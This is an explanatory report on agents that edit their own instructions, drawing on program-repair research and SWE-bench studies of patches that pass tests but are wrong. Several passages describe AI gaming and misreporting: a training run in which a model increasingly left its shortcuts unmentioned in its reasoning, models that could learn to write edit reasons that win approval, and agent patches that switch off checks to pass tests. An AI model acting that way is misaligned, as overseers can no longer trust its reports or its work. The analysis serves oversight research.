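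The link between two instructions can be much less obvious than this. According to the agent, the answer to the receipt question that Synapse started to get wrong had relied on an instruction next to the edited one. Renaming is also riskier in a skill than in code. Changing "customer" to "account holder" throughout a program would not affect its behavior, but the same change in a skill might make a model start refusing refunds to a customer's spouse.

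*Palimpsest* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the effect of a set of edits depends on the program that reads the edited text. The system it describes, also called Palimpsest, answers questions about rooms filmed on video, such as which object is closest to the microwave. It builds a record of the objects in the room, with their names, positions and supporting video frames, and corrects the record through a fixed set of operations. Ordinary programs then read the record and compute the answers. The researchers ran an older and a newer version of these programs on each of two sets of records, from before and after the last round of changes. The scores below are out of 100, on 6,158 questions.

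| | Older reading program | Newer reading program |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier records | 59.3 | 62.7 |
| Later records | 60.8 | 67.2 |

The same changes to the records added 1.5 points with the older program and 4.5 with the newer one. They lowered the score on 9 questions with the older program and on 462 with the newer one. Much of the difference arose because the older program ignored some of the new fields. The newer program also improved the answers without any change to the records. On route-planning questions, it raised the score from 31.4 to 55.4 by fixing a fault in how the older program read the question.

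For an agent with a skill, replacing the language model is the closest equivalent to replacing the reading program. A new model can change what the agent does under every instruction in the skill, and a log of edits would not record the replacement.

### Which kinds of edit go wrong

An edit's type can help a reviewer decide where to look, though it doesn't show whether the edit is right. Palimpsest logged 19,018 accepted edits of eight types. Gu and colleagues sampled 30 of each type and had a language model, Claude, judge them. They gave Claude the recorded change, up to four video views with the object marked and, where available, the benchmark's annotations. An edit counted as correct if the marked object supported the change.

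| Type of edit | Edits in the log | Correct | Incorrect | Undetermined | Share correct, leaving out undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw an object | 3,018 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Promote a tentative object | 182 | 22 | 3 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Relabel an object | 4,011 | 24 | 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| Remove a name | 4,611 | 26 | 1 | 3 | 0.96 |
| Add a name | 6,893 | 21 | 6 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Detect a missing object | 222 | 23 | 5 | 2 | 0.82 |
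| Promote a tentative object because a question mentions it | 38 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0.44 |
| Attach an unmatched phrase to an object | 43 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 0.62 |

Weighted by how common each type is, the share correct is about 0.88, or 0.78 if every undetermined case counts as wrong.

The two weakest types are both fallbacks. Palimpsest uses them when a question mentions an object that it can't find in its records, on the assumption that the object is in the room. In one failure, it attached the phrase "wall clock" to a light. The table also has two kinds of promotion, both of which turn a tentative object into one that the programs can use. The share correct is 0.88 when the promotion follows a routine inspection and 0.44 when it is a fallback. A log that listed both as "promote" would hide this difference, so a useful log needs to record what prompted each edit as well as the operation.

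At the rates in the table, a reviewer who checked only the two weak types would miss more than 98 percent of the wrong edits. Those types make up only 81 edits, and nearly half of those would be wrong, while the whole log would contain about 2,300 wrong edits. About 1,500 of the wrong edits would be added names, a type with a fairly good record that Palimpsest uses very often. The number of wrong edits also doesn't measure harm, because one edit can affect the answers to several questions.

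These figures are rough. With 30 edits per type, the uncertainty range for attached phrases is 0.43 to 0.78, which overlaps with the range for added names. A model judged the edits, and Gu and colleagues didn't record its exact version. In a separate sample of 40 later edits, a person checked a model's verdicts and agreed with all of them: 32 correct, 5 incorrect and 3 undetermined. Checking existing verdicts is a weaker test than judging the edits afresh.

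The records as a whole also didn't get cleaner, even though a high share of the edits were correct. In 281 rooms where the researchers could compare the records with annotations, duplicates rose from 19.1 to 29.2 percent of the entries that could be matched to an annotated kind of object. A combined measure of missing and spurious objects barely changed, from 50.4 to 49.6. Some of the new duplicates had probably been in the records all along under a wrong name, and became visible as duplicates when Palimpsest corrected the name without merging the entries.

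### The agent's stated reason

Many audit records include a reason for the edit. For the refund edit, the record might look like this:

```
operation   SET_FIELD
target      AUTO_REFUND_LIMIT
old value   500
new value   5000
evidence    task 3107: customer waited two days for approval
reason      avoids delays on routine refunds
```

Software can fill in the first four lines from the edit itself. It can also confirm that task 3107 exists and that the customer waited two days. The model writes the last line, and checking the form of the edit can't show whether that line is true. A reviewer can investigate it, for instance by counting how many delayed refunds were for amounts between 500 and 5,000.

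Training can also make what a model writes about its own decisions less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

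Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Shortcut-related words became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while shortcut-related features became 26 percent more common in the solutions. Anyone judging by the reasoning alone would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

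This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, and it concerned reasoning during tasks, not reasons attached to edits. But the same pressure could arise in a system that corrects itself. If reviewers approve edits more readily when the reasons sound good, and developers then train the model on the approved edits, the model learns to write reasons that win approval, whether or not they are accurate. Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

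### Repairs that need several changes at once

The main drawback of small edits is that some faults can't be fixed one small edit at a time. Suppose the company that processes refunds changes its software to take amounts in cents. The agent still sends "40" for a refund of 40 euros, so the customer receives 40 cents. The software returns 40, and the agent tells the customer that 40 euros are on the way. To repair this, the refund step and the message step both have to change. The refund step has to multiply the amount by 100 before sending it, and the message step has to divide the returned amount by 100.

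| Version | Customer receives | Message to the customer | Payment test | Message test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | €0.40 | €40 | fails | passes |
| Refund step edited | €40 | €4,000 | passes | fails |
| Message step edited | €0.40 | €0.40 | fails | fails |
| Both edited | €40 | €40 | passes | passes |

Either edit alone breaks the message test, which passed before. A system that tests every edit separately and rejects any regression would reject both and never reach the correct version. Letting one patch contain several edits and testing them together solves this, but a reviewer then has to understand how the edits interact, which is harder than reading a single new line.

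How often real faults need more than one small change is an empirical question, and one figure from program repair has had wide circulation. Eladawy and colleagues write that only 7.7 percent of industrial defects had human-written fixes localized enough for most current repair tools. Their source is Noda and colleagues' study at Fujitsu, which examined 13 years of changes to one large business system with 158 Java projects and 3.5 million lines of code. The researchers narrowed the bugs down in stages:

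| Bugs | Number | Share of those that needed a change to production files |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as resolved | 6,551 | |
| Linked to at least one change that fixed them | 5,857 | |
| Needed a change to at least one production file | 5,284 | 100% |
| Needed a change to only one production file, written in Java | 1,439 | 27.2% |
| Needed a change to a single statement | 406 | 7.7% |

The 7.7 percent figure therefore applies to one company's system and to tools that could change only one statement, as was true of most tools in 2020. The researchers included fixes that took up several lines if a programmer could have written them as a single statement. Even so, the figure may understate what small edits can do, since programmers sometimes change more than they need to. The share also depends heavily on which bugs are studied. In Defects4J, a collection of open-source bugs commonly used to evaluate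 repair tools, 24.8 percent of the bugs had single-line fixes, about three times the share at Fujitsu.

Bugs small enough for a tool to attempt were still hard to repair. Noda and colleagues ran a tool called Elixir on the 20 most recent single-statement bugs, after writing tests for the 18 that no existing test exposed. Elixir repaired two correctly. Two of the failures needed a check for a missing value that came directly from another function, and Elixir could add such a check only if the value was in a variable. Two more needed a specific number, such as 2 or 4, that appeared nowhere in the code Elixir was allowed to copy from. For the remaining 14, Elixir could in principle have made the right edit but didn't rank it highly enough among the candidates. After the researchers added an edit type for the missing-value case and changed where Elixir looked for material to copy, it repaired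 8 of the 20.

No comparable count exists for skills. A skill is much shorter than a business system, and one new sentence can be general enough to cover many cases, so the share of faults that one edit can fix may well be higher. The agent experiments so far don't establish this, because ANNEAL's stress tests mostly used faults that matched its edit types, and PatchWrite rewrites a whole section when its small edits fail.

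### Sending larger changes to a person

One way to address the problem is to let the agent make small edits automatically and send everything else to a person. The guarantees on form then still hold for every edit the agent makes alone, and the harder repairs can still be made.

This could leave the person with a lot of work. If an agent's faults had the same mix as the bugs at Fujitsu, a system limited to single statements would leave at least 92 of every 100 repairs to the person. Allowing changes anywhere within one Java file would reduce that to about 73, but the automatic edits would be much larger. Either way, the person gets the changes that are hardest to understand. Developers at Fujitsu were also concerned that generated patches would take a long time to review because the patches come without explanations. An agent can supply an explanation, but the reviewer then has to check that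 too.

Waiting for approval can leave tasks failing. ANNEAL sent every login-token change to a person for approval, and none of the affected tasks recovered. A team that finds the queue too long will be tempted to widen the range of automatic edits, and the guarantees weaken each time it does.

Size is also a poor basis for deciding which edits to refer to a person. A size rule would refer the renaming edit and let the refund limit edit through. It would also miss a large change made through a series of small edits, whether or not the agent meant to split it up. Better grounds for referral are the target of the edit (spending limits, permissions, who receives data, when to ask for approval), a poor track record for that type of edit in similar situations, and the total change since a person last approved the agent's instructions.

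When a larger repair does go to a person, the agent can still present it as typed edits rather than a free rewrite. In the cents example, the agent could submit its two typed edits as one patch, with test results for each edit alone and for both together. The reviewer would see which two steps change and why neither edit works alone, and could accept or reject them as a unit.

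## Do repair tools with few edit operations avoid overfitting patches?

Early repair tools did not avoid overfitting patches. Between 2009 and about 2015, the best-known general-purpose tools had only a handful of edit operations, and most of their plausible patches were wrong. They worked under tighter limits than most self-correcting agents do today, so their record is a natural test of whether a short list of operations prevents bad corrections. One large difference limits the comparison, because the early tools had almost no guidance in choosing among the permitted edits, whereas an agent's language model has learned from a great deal of human-written code and text.

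### How GenProg looked for patches

GenProg grew out of Weimer and colleagues' 2009 tool and works much like it. Its three operations delete, replace or insert a whole statement, and it can still only copy new statements from elsewhere in the same program. The theory is that code a programmer got wrong in one place is often right in another. This is stricter than agent systems such as Synapse, which lets the model write any text into a rewritten instruction.

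*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes how GenProg searches for a patch. GenProg generates a batch of random patches and runs the tests on each one. Patches that pass more tests are more likely to survive into the next batch, where GenProg combines and alters them. The search stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

The test score gives the search little guidance. Most bugs in GenProg's main benchmark had only one failing test, so a patch that broke no other tests scored either the same as the unrepaired program or perfectly. A rival tool, RSRepair, replaced the genetic search with single random edits, and its developers reported that it found patches faster.

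The repair tools GenProg, AE and RSRepair could only remove or copy existing statements, and their published results looked strong. GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. AE reportedly fixed 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair reportedly fixed all 24 of the bugs its developers tried.

### Checking the published patches

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded the patches and reran the tests. Most of the patches failed tests that they had supposedly passed. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only the program's exit code, not its output. For the PHP language, the test script itself ran on the patched version, so a patch that crashed PHP could count as a success.

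The researchers then examined each plausible patch and wrote new tests to expose the wrong ones.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Patches checked | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Share of plausible patches that overfit | 95% | 91% | 89% |
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

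Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, cite this study's overfitting rates as 92 to 98 percent. Those figures match the share of attempted bugs for which a tool found no correct patch (22 of 24 for RSRepair and 103 of 105 for GenProg), so they include bugs for which the tool had no plausible patch. The rate per plausible patch is nearly as high, at 89 to 95 percent, and is a better measure of how far to trust a patch that passes its tests.

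Most of these patches worked by removing something. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches had the same effect as a single deletion or an early exit, as did 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Often the failing test was the only one that used a feature, so a tool could pass the whole suite by disabling that feature.

An invented example, modelled on the cases in that study, shows why the permitted operations made this worse. A program should refuse images with more than a million pixels, but it also refuses images with exactly a million:

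```python
def open_image(width, height):
    if width * height >= 1_000_000:
        raise ValueError("image too large")
    return load(width, height)
```

The correct patch changes `>=` to `>`. A wrong patch deletes the check.

| Image | Right result | Original | Check deleted | `>=` changed to `>` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 500 (test 1) | opens | opens | opens | opens |
| 1,000 × 1,000 (test 2) | opens | refused | opens | opens |
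| 5,000 × 5,000 (no test) | refused | refused | opens | refused |

GenProg can produce the wrong patch in one step by deleting the check. The right patch changes the comparison, but GenProg edits only whole statements, so it can make that change only if the corrected statement already appears elsewhere in the program.

One set of libtiff patches removed a faulty overflow check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker run their own code. Other patches left programs unable to do standard tasks, such as decompressing files.

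Better tests exposed GenProg's wrong patches but didn't help it find correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added a test against every known wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the bugs it had patched wrongly. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added two more tests to exclude those, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg couldn't generate the correct patches. The search space of a later tool, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have made only 3 of those. In a separate study they cite, only 3 to 17 percent of programmers' changes could be built entirely from existing lines of code.

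For oversight, producing no patch is much better than producing a wrong one, since everyone can see that the bug is still there. But it took strong tests to get this result, because limiting GenProg to three edit operations was not enough.

### Tools that only remove code

If nearly all the patches amounted to deletions, a tool limited to such patches might do just as well. Qi and colleagues built one called Kali, which can delete a statement or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. Kali had fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per bug, while the earlier tools seem to have had tens of thousands.

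Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, the same totals as AE and slightly more than GenProg. For all three tools, about 11 percent of the bugs with a plausible patch also had a correct one. GenProg's ability to copy code gave it almost no advantage on these bugs, and Kali's much smaller set of edits did not make its plausible patches more likely to be correct.

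Kali's wrong patches were still useful as clues to where the bug was. Of the 24 bugs for which it found only wrong patches, 13 had a Kali patch on the same line that the developers later changed, and another 5 had one in the same function.

That benefit was smaller in a later, broader study. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) ran a Java version of Kali on 1,918 failed builds (automatic runs that compile and test a program after a change) from 674 projects. Each build had exactly one failing or crashing test. Kali found a plausible patch for 52 builds, or 2.7 percent, compared with 26 percent of the C bugs. Only two of the 52 had a correct patch. In 14 cases, the researchers could compare Kali's patch with a developer's fix to the program itself, and the two overlapped in only 4.

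The researchers also worked out why the tests had accepted each patch:

| Reason | Builds |
|---|---|
| The patch was correct | 2 |
| The tests checked too little | 24 |
| The test passed or failed at random | 11 |
| The test expected the wrong result | 9 |
| The patch stopped the test's check from running | 6 |

In one build in the last group, a test checked a record's priority only if the record had one. The patch deleted the line that wrote the priority, so the test had nothing to check and passed. In the 11 random cases, the patch had nothing to do with the test passing. An edit to an agent's skill could easily appear to work for the same reason, because a language model can succeed on a second attempt with no edit at all. Ginelli and colleagues suggest running the failing test several times before accepting a patch.

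### What held-out tests found

Smith and colleagues tested GenProg and RSRepair (which they call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) on much simpler programs. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short C programs, written by students in an introductory course. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each program had two sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one produced by a test generator, so the researchers could give a tool one set and judge its patches with the other.

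In the main experiment, the tools tried to repair 778 versions that failed the instructor's tests. GenProg found a plausible patch for 466 of them and RSRepair for 444. The median patch from either tool passed only 75 percent of the held-out tests.

RSRepair makes one edit per patch and GenProg can combine several, yet in this experiment their patches passed similar shares of the held-out tests on average, 72.1 percent for RSRepair and 68.7 percent for GenProg. Removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches didn't reduce overfitting either. The students were free to rewrite anything, and their own fixes overfitted to a similar degree. This rough comparison between restricted and free editing shows no clear advantage for the restriction, though the students were beginners and the course software told them only how many tests had passed.

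The tools did the most harm to programs that were nearly right. When a program already passed most of its tests, RSRepair was more likely to break something than to fix something. Most skills that an agent edits will already work most of the time, since nobody would deploy an agent that usually fails.

Motwani, Soto and colleagues repeated the test on 357 real bugs from five large Java programs (*Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, 2020). They rebuilt GenProg and RSRepair for Java and added PAR and SimFix, two tools that use patterns from past fixes. Depending on the tool, 13.8 to 46.1 percent of the patches passed all the held-out tests (the paper's introduction gives the upper figure as 41.6), and patches typically broke more than they repaired.

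The Java study also complicates the advice to write better tests. In the earlier study of student programs, giving the tools more of the tests led to better patches. In the Java programs, test suites with higher coverage (those that ran more of the code) were associated with slightly worse patches. Motwani and colleagues call this effect extremely small, and they still found a slight benefit from having more tests. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one used the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage.

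Coverage is also a poor guide to what a test can catch. In one of the Java builds that Kali patched, a test sent a web request and checked only the status code of the reply. The patch deleted the line that added the request's headers, and the test passed. Likewise, tests that cover every step of an agent's procedure may still miss a bad edit.

Tools that choose their edits less randomly also overfit. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) studied Angelix, which uses the tests to work out what value a suspect expression should have, then builds a new expression that produces it. By default, Angelix changes at most two expressions and prefers the new version closest to the old one.

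In their example, the original expression is `x - y`, and a test shows that the result should be 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both `y - x` and `x` pass the test. Angelix would tend to pick `y - x` because it keeps the subtraction. But when x is 3 and y is 10, `y - x` gives 7 and `x` gives 3. The test doesn't show which is right, so preferring the minimal change is a guess about what the programmer meant.

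According to Ye and colleagues, the study found that 73 to 81 percent of the patches for two collections of small programs overfitted. In their own collection of 638 patches from 14 Java repair tools, earlier researchers had labeled a smaller share as overfitting, 381 patches or 60 percent. Those researchers had often built the tools, and Ye and colleagues found that at least ten of the patches labeled correct were wrong.

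### How rare correct patches are

*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) counts the patches that tools could have produced, while the studies above judge the patches they did produce. It uses 69 of the 105 C bugs, since the other 36 turned out to be deliberate changes to the programs.

The study covered two tools, SPR and Prophet, which use the same list of edit operations. The tools can tighten or loosen a condition, make a statement conditional, add a conditional exit, set a variable's starting value, replace a value, or copy a statement and alter it. They differ in the order they try patches. SPR follows hand-written rules, and Prophet uses a statistical model trained on programmers' past fixes.

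Even the widest set of edits contained no correct patch for 45 of the 69 bugs. Of the other 24 bugs, 15 had at most one correct patch, and none had more than four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were far more common. The table shows what Prophet found for the 24 bugs with a correct patch in at least one configuration, using its standard configuration and 12 hours per bug.

| | PHP | Other programs |
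|---|---|---|
| Bugs with a plausible patch | 13 | 9 |
| Plausible patches found | 285 | 2,564 |
| Correct patches among them | 18 | 7 |
| Share correct | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Bugs where the first plausible patch was correct | 10 | 5 |

Long and Rinard attribute PHP's much lower number of wrong patches to its 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any of the other programs had. A plausible patch picked at random would rarely have been correct outside PHP, but Prophet's ordering put a correct patch first for 5 of the 9 bugs.

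Long and Rinard then varied how much the tools could change. The smallest configuration covers the 100 most suspicious statements, the standard one 200, and the largest 2,000. The largest also allows more complex conditions and replacement values. The table gives the number of bugs for PHP and the other programs combined.

| | Smallest | Standard | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch within reach | 16 | 19 | 24 |
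| Prophet finds a correct patch first | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| Prophet finds a wrong plausible patch first | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Prophet finds nothing in 12 hours | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| SPR finds a correct patch first | 9 | 11 | 7 |

The rows for wrong patches and for timeouts count only bugs with a correct patch in the search space. The largest configuration has correct patches for five more bugs in its search space than the standard one, but Prophet found correct patches for nine fewer bugs. Faster computers could help with the seven timeouts but not with the 11 bugs where Prophet found a wrong patch first.

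This is the best evidence for restricting edits, because a wider choice of edits made the results worse. But the smallest configuration also did worse than the standard one, because it excluded the correct patches for three bugs. Although 24 bugs are too few to identify the best size precisely, the results show that a tool can permit too few edits as well as too many.

### What a restriction does to the odds

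Suppose one correct patch and twenty overfitting ones all pass a bug's tests. A tool that picks one at random has a 1 in 21 chance (4.8 percent) of picking the correct patch. If limiting the tool's edit operations rules out ten of the overfitting patches, the chance rises to 1 in 11 (9.1 percent). But it falls to zero if the limit rules out the correct patch, even if most of the overfitting ones are also gone.

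More generally, suppose that there are *c* correct patches and *w* wrong ones, and that a restriction keeps a share *a* of the correct patches and a share *b* of the wrong ones. Then

```
chance that a random pick is correct = a·c / (a·c + b·w)

correct patches per wrong patch      = (a / b) × (c / w)
```

The restriction improves the ratio only if it removes wrong patches at a higher rate than correct ones (*a* > *b*). The number of permitted operations doesn't appear in the formula.

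The next table applies this to 100 imaginary bugs, each of which starts with one correct patch and twenty wrong ones.

| Restriction | Bugs that keep their correct patch | Wrong patches left per bug | Expected correct repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 4.8 |
| Removes half of each kind | 50 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Removes most correct patches and half the wrong ones | 15 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Removes few correct patches and most wrong ones | 90 | 5 | 15 |

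Halving everything makes the tool faster and its edits easier to list, but the edits are no more likely to be right. GenProg was probably closer to the third row. The figure of 15 comes from the 3 in 20 correct SPR patches that GenProg could also have made. The share of wrong patches removed is an assumption.

Ordering candidate patches well can make the first one that passes the tests more likely to be correct, without removing any candidates. Prophet and SPR can make the same edits, but in the standard configuration Prophet's first plausible patch was correct for 15 bugs and SPR's for 11. A tool that stops at the first passing patch can still miss a correct one further down the list, but a reviewer could ask to see the next few.

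### Restrictions based on past fixes

A developer who wants to remove mostly wrong patches has to know something about what right and wrong patches look like, and past fixes are the obvious source. PAR has 12 templates, each an editing script based on a pattern its developers saw in programmers' fixes. SimFix extracts its patterns from past fixes automatically, and so does Getafix, one of two repair tools in use at Facebook. Templates can produce correct patches that GenProg can't, because they can change part of a statement, while GenProg has to find the whole corrected line elsewhere in the program.

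The evidence that templates alone prevent overfitting is weak. Qi and colleagues asked for PAR's original patches several times and never got them, so nobody outside the project checked them in 2015. When Motwani and colleagues rebuilt PAR and tested it alongside SimFix, most of each tool's patches failed at least one held-out test.

In *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (2016), Tan, Yoshida and colleagues took the opposite approach and listed changes that a tool must not make. They argued that templates may restrict the search too much and lead a tool to force every bug into one of them. Developers can add the list to any search-based tool, and the team tried it with GenProg and SPR. The resulting patches deleted less functionality and more often pointed to the right lines or functions, and the tools mostly found them faster.

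Later work tried the same idea in Java. One plausible patch had changed a loop so that it never ran, and another had replaced the whole body of a method with an instruction to exit the program. *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools* reports that rules against such changes cut the number of plausible patches from 67 to 29 across 14 bugs and shortened the average repair time by 22.6 percent. The share of correct patches more than doubled if the rules removed no correct ones, but the two totals aren't enough to tell whether they did.

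The condition matters because deletion is sometimes right. Qi and colleagues report that for two of the bugs Kali repaired correctly, the developers also deleted an `if` statement. A blanket rule against deleting control statements would have blocked both repairs. Of the 52 Java builds that Ginelli and colleagues examined, developers fixed six by removing code or undoing a change. A rule that sends such deletions to a person would keep the correct ones available, but it would mean more reviewing.

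Two tools with nearly the same permitted edits show how much it matters which edit a tool chooses. Nopol and ACS both repair only the conditions of `if` statements. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, Le, Bao and colleagues (2018) drew a random sample of patches that earlier researchers had labeled. Of the 95 Nopol patches in the sample, 6 (6 percent) were correct, compared with 14 of the 18 ACS patches (78 percent). The main difference they describe between the tools is that ACS ranks its candidate conditions. The comparison isn't controlled, since the tools may have patched different bugs and some of the labels came from researchers who had worked on ACS. Still, it is hard to attribute so large a gap to the kind of edit when both tools make the same kind.

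Information from normal use can also narrow the choice of patches. ClearView, a tool for keeping programs running under attack, monitors a program during normal operation to learn which conditions always hold, such as limits on a value. When an attack breaks one of these conditions, ClearView patches the program to restore that condition. In a test with ten security holes in the Firefox browser, it closed nine after trying at most three patches for each. Qi and colleagues judged at least four of the nine patches correct, although ClearView was designed only to keep the browser running. It works partly because it handles a narrow class of faults.

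### What this means for an agent's edit list

The restrictions with the best results draw on past fixes, a record of bad edits or observations of normal behavior in addition to the tests. A language model may supply some of this knowledge when it proposes an edit, but we would need measurements on current coding agents, which mostly edit freely, to tell whether that is enough. A fixed list of operations adds to the model's knowledge only if somebody chose the operations with likely mistakes in mind.

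Deleting an instruction can produce a patch that overfits the tests. Suppose the hotel agent's tasks sometimes fail because travellers don't reply when it asks about a non-refundable rate. Deleting the instruction to ask makes those tasks succeed, and the patch passes every test unless one checks that the agent asked. Synapse's operations include deleting an instruction and weakening "must" to "may", so its list permits this patch.

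ANNEAL's list of edit operations has no deletion, but ANNEAL could still disable a step by adding a precondition that no request can meet. Kali does the same to a block of code when it sets a condition to false. A useful rule therefore has to cover an edit's effect as well as its type. For example, it could require a person to approve any edit that removes a confirmation, limit or notification in cases where it used to occur. Software can catch some of these edits from their type, but to catch the rest it has to run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare what they do.

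## How often do freely editing coding agents pass the tests with wrong patches?

In studies from 2025 and 2026 of agents that could change any part of a program, roughly 10 to 25 percent of the patches that passed a benchmark's tests were wrong. For early repair tools, which were limited to a handful of operations, the figure was 89 to 95 percent. Today's language models are also much better at writing code, so this difference isn't evidence that free editing is safer.

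### How SWE-bench judges a patch

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, SWE-bench. It gives an agent a real issue, such as a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the developers resolved the issue. It then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these fail on the old code, and others check that existing features still work. Many studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks chosen after engineers tried to screen out unfair ones.

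Because these tests are held out, a patch that passes them has cleared a higher bar than the early tools' plausible patches.

Agents do worse when they work towards tests they can see. Wu and colleagues checked language models' patches for 449 tasks against tests that a program had generated from the issue. Among the patches that passed, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (22 percent) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33 percent) failed the held-out tests. The models then revised their patches in response to the generated tests. For each model, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but the number that also passed the held-out tests rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o.

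### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether patches that pass tests are good enough to use. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 agent patches for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each patch.

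The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already merged into their code. They accepted only 68 percent of them, so these decisions vary a good deal even for patches that were once good enough to merge. METR used 68 percent as the baseline, so it would count a 34 percent acceptance rate for a model's patches as 50 percent of the human level.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for their inconsistency.

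This is not a rate of overfitting, because maintainers rejected patches for several kinds of reason:

- The patch didn't fix the issue, or had bugs of its own.
- The patch fixed the issue but broke other code.
- The code was wordy, badly styled or out of line with the project's conventions.

Only the first two make a patch wrong, and the mix varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5 wrote considerably lower-quality code than Anthropic's models.

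The agents had one attempt each and couldn't revise their patches after feedback, whereas human contributors normally can. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a basic limit on what agents can do, and suggests that better prompting might close much of it. The five models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that projects usually run on new code.

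### Comparing agents' patches with the developers' fixes

Researchers can separate wrong behavior from poor style by running an agent's patch and the developers' fix on the same new inputs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) reports this comparison for 877 passing patches from three agents.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8 percent) failed. They then had a language model compare each patch with the developers' fix and write tests that would pass on one and fail on the other. On these tests, 260 patches (29.6 percent) behaved differently from the developers' fix, and 215 of those had passed all of the project's own tests.

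A difference isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke something that used to work | 11 |
| Wrong: fixed only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: made an unrelated change in behavior | 3 |
| Wrong: made a faulty change | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

From this sample, they estimate that about 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong. The estimate counts only clear errors, so it would rise if many of the uncertain patches were also wrong.

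One of the wrong patches concerned sympy, a mathematics library that refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. A bug made it refuse ordinary points too whenever a setting called `evaluate` was off. In simplified form, the agent made this change:

```diff
- if has_imaginary(coordinates):
+ if evaluate and has_imaginary(coordinates):
      raise ValueError
```

The developers corrected the way the program recognizes an imaginary number. The agent switched off the check instead.

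| Point | Right result | Original | Agent's patch | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), `evaluate` off | accepted | refused | accepted | accepted |
| (*i*, 1), `evaluate` off | refused | refused | accepted | refused |

SWE-bench's tests for this issue didn't include the second case. The mistake closely resembles what GenProg did when it deleted a check to make a test pass.

Stronger tests find more errors. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They had a language model write tests for code near each fix. The model then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches (19.8 percent), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

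Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that were too strict because they depended on details of the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8 percent figure. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely lowers the count to 1,683 patches, or 15 percent. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete fixes.

The measured rate depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers check the patches. An earlier set of added tests, from *UTBoost* (2025), rejects only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1 percent.

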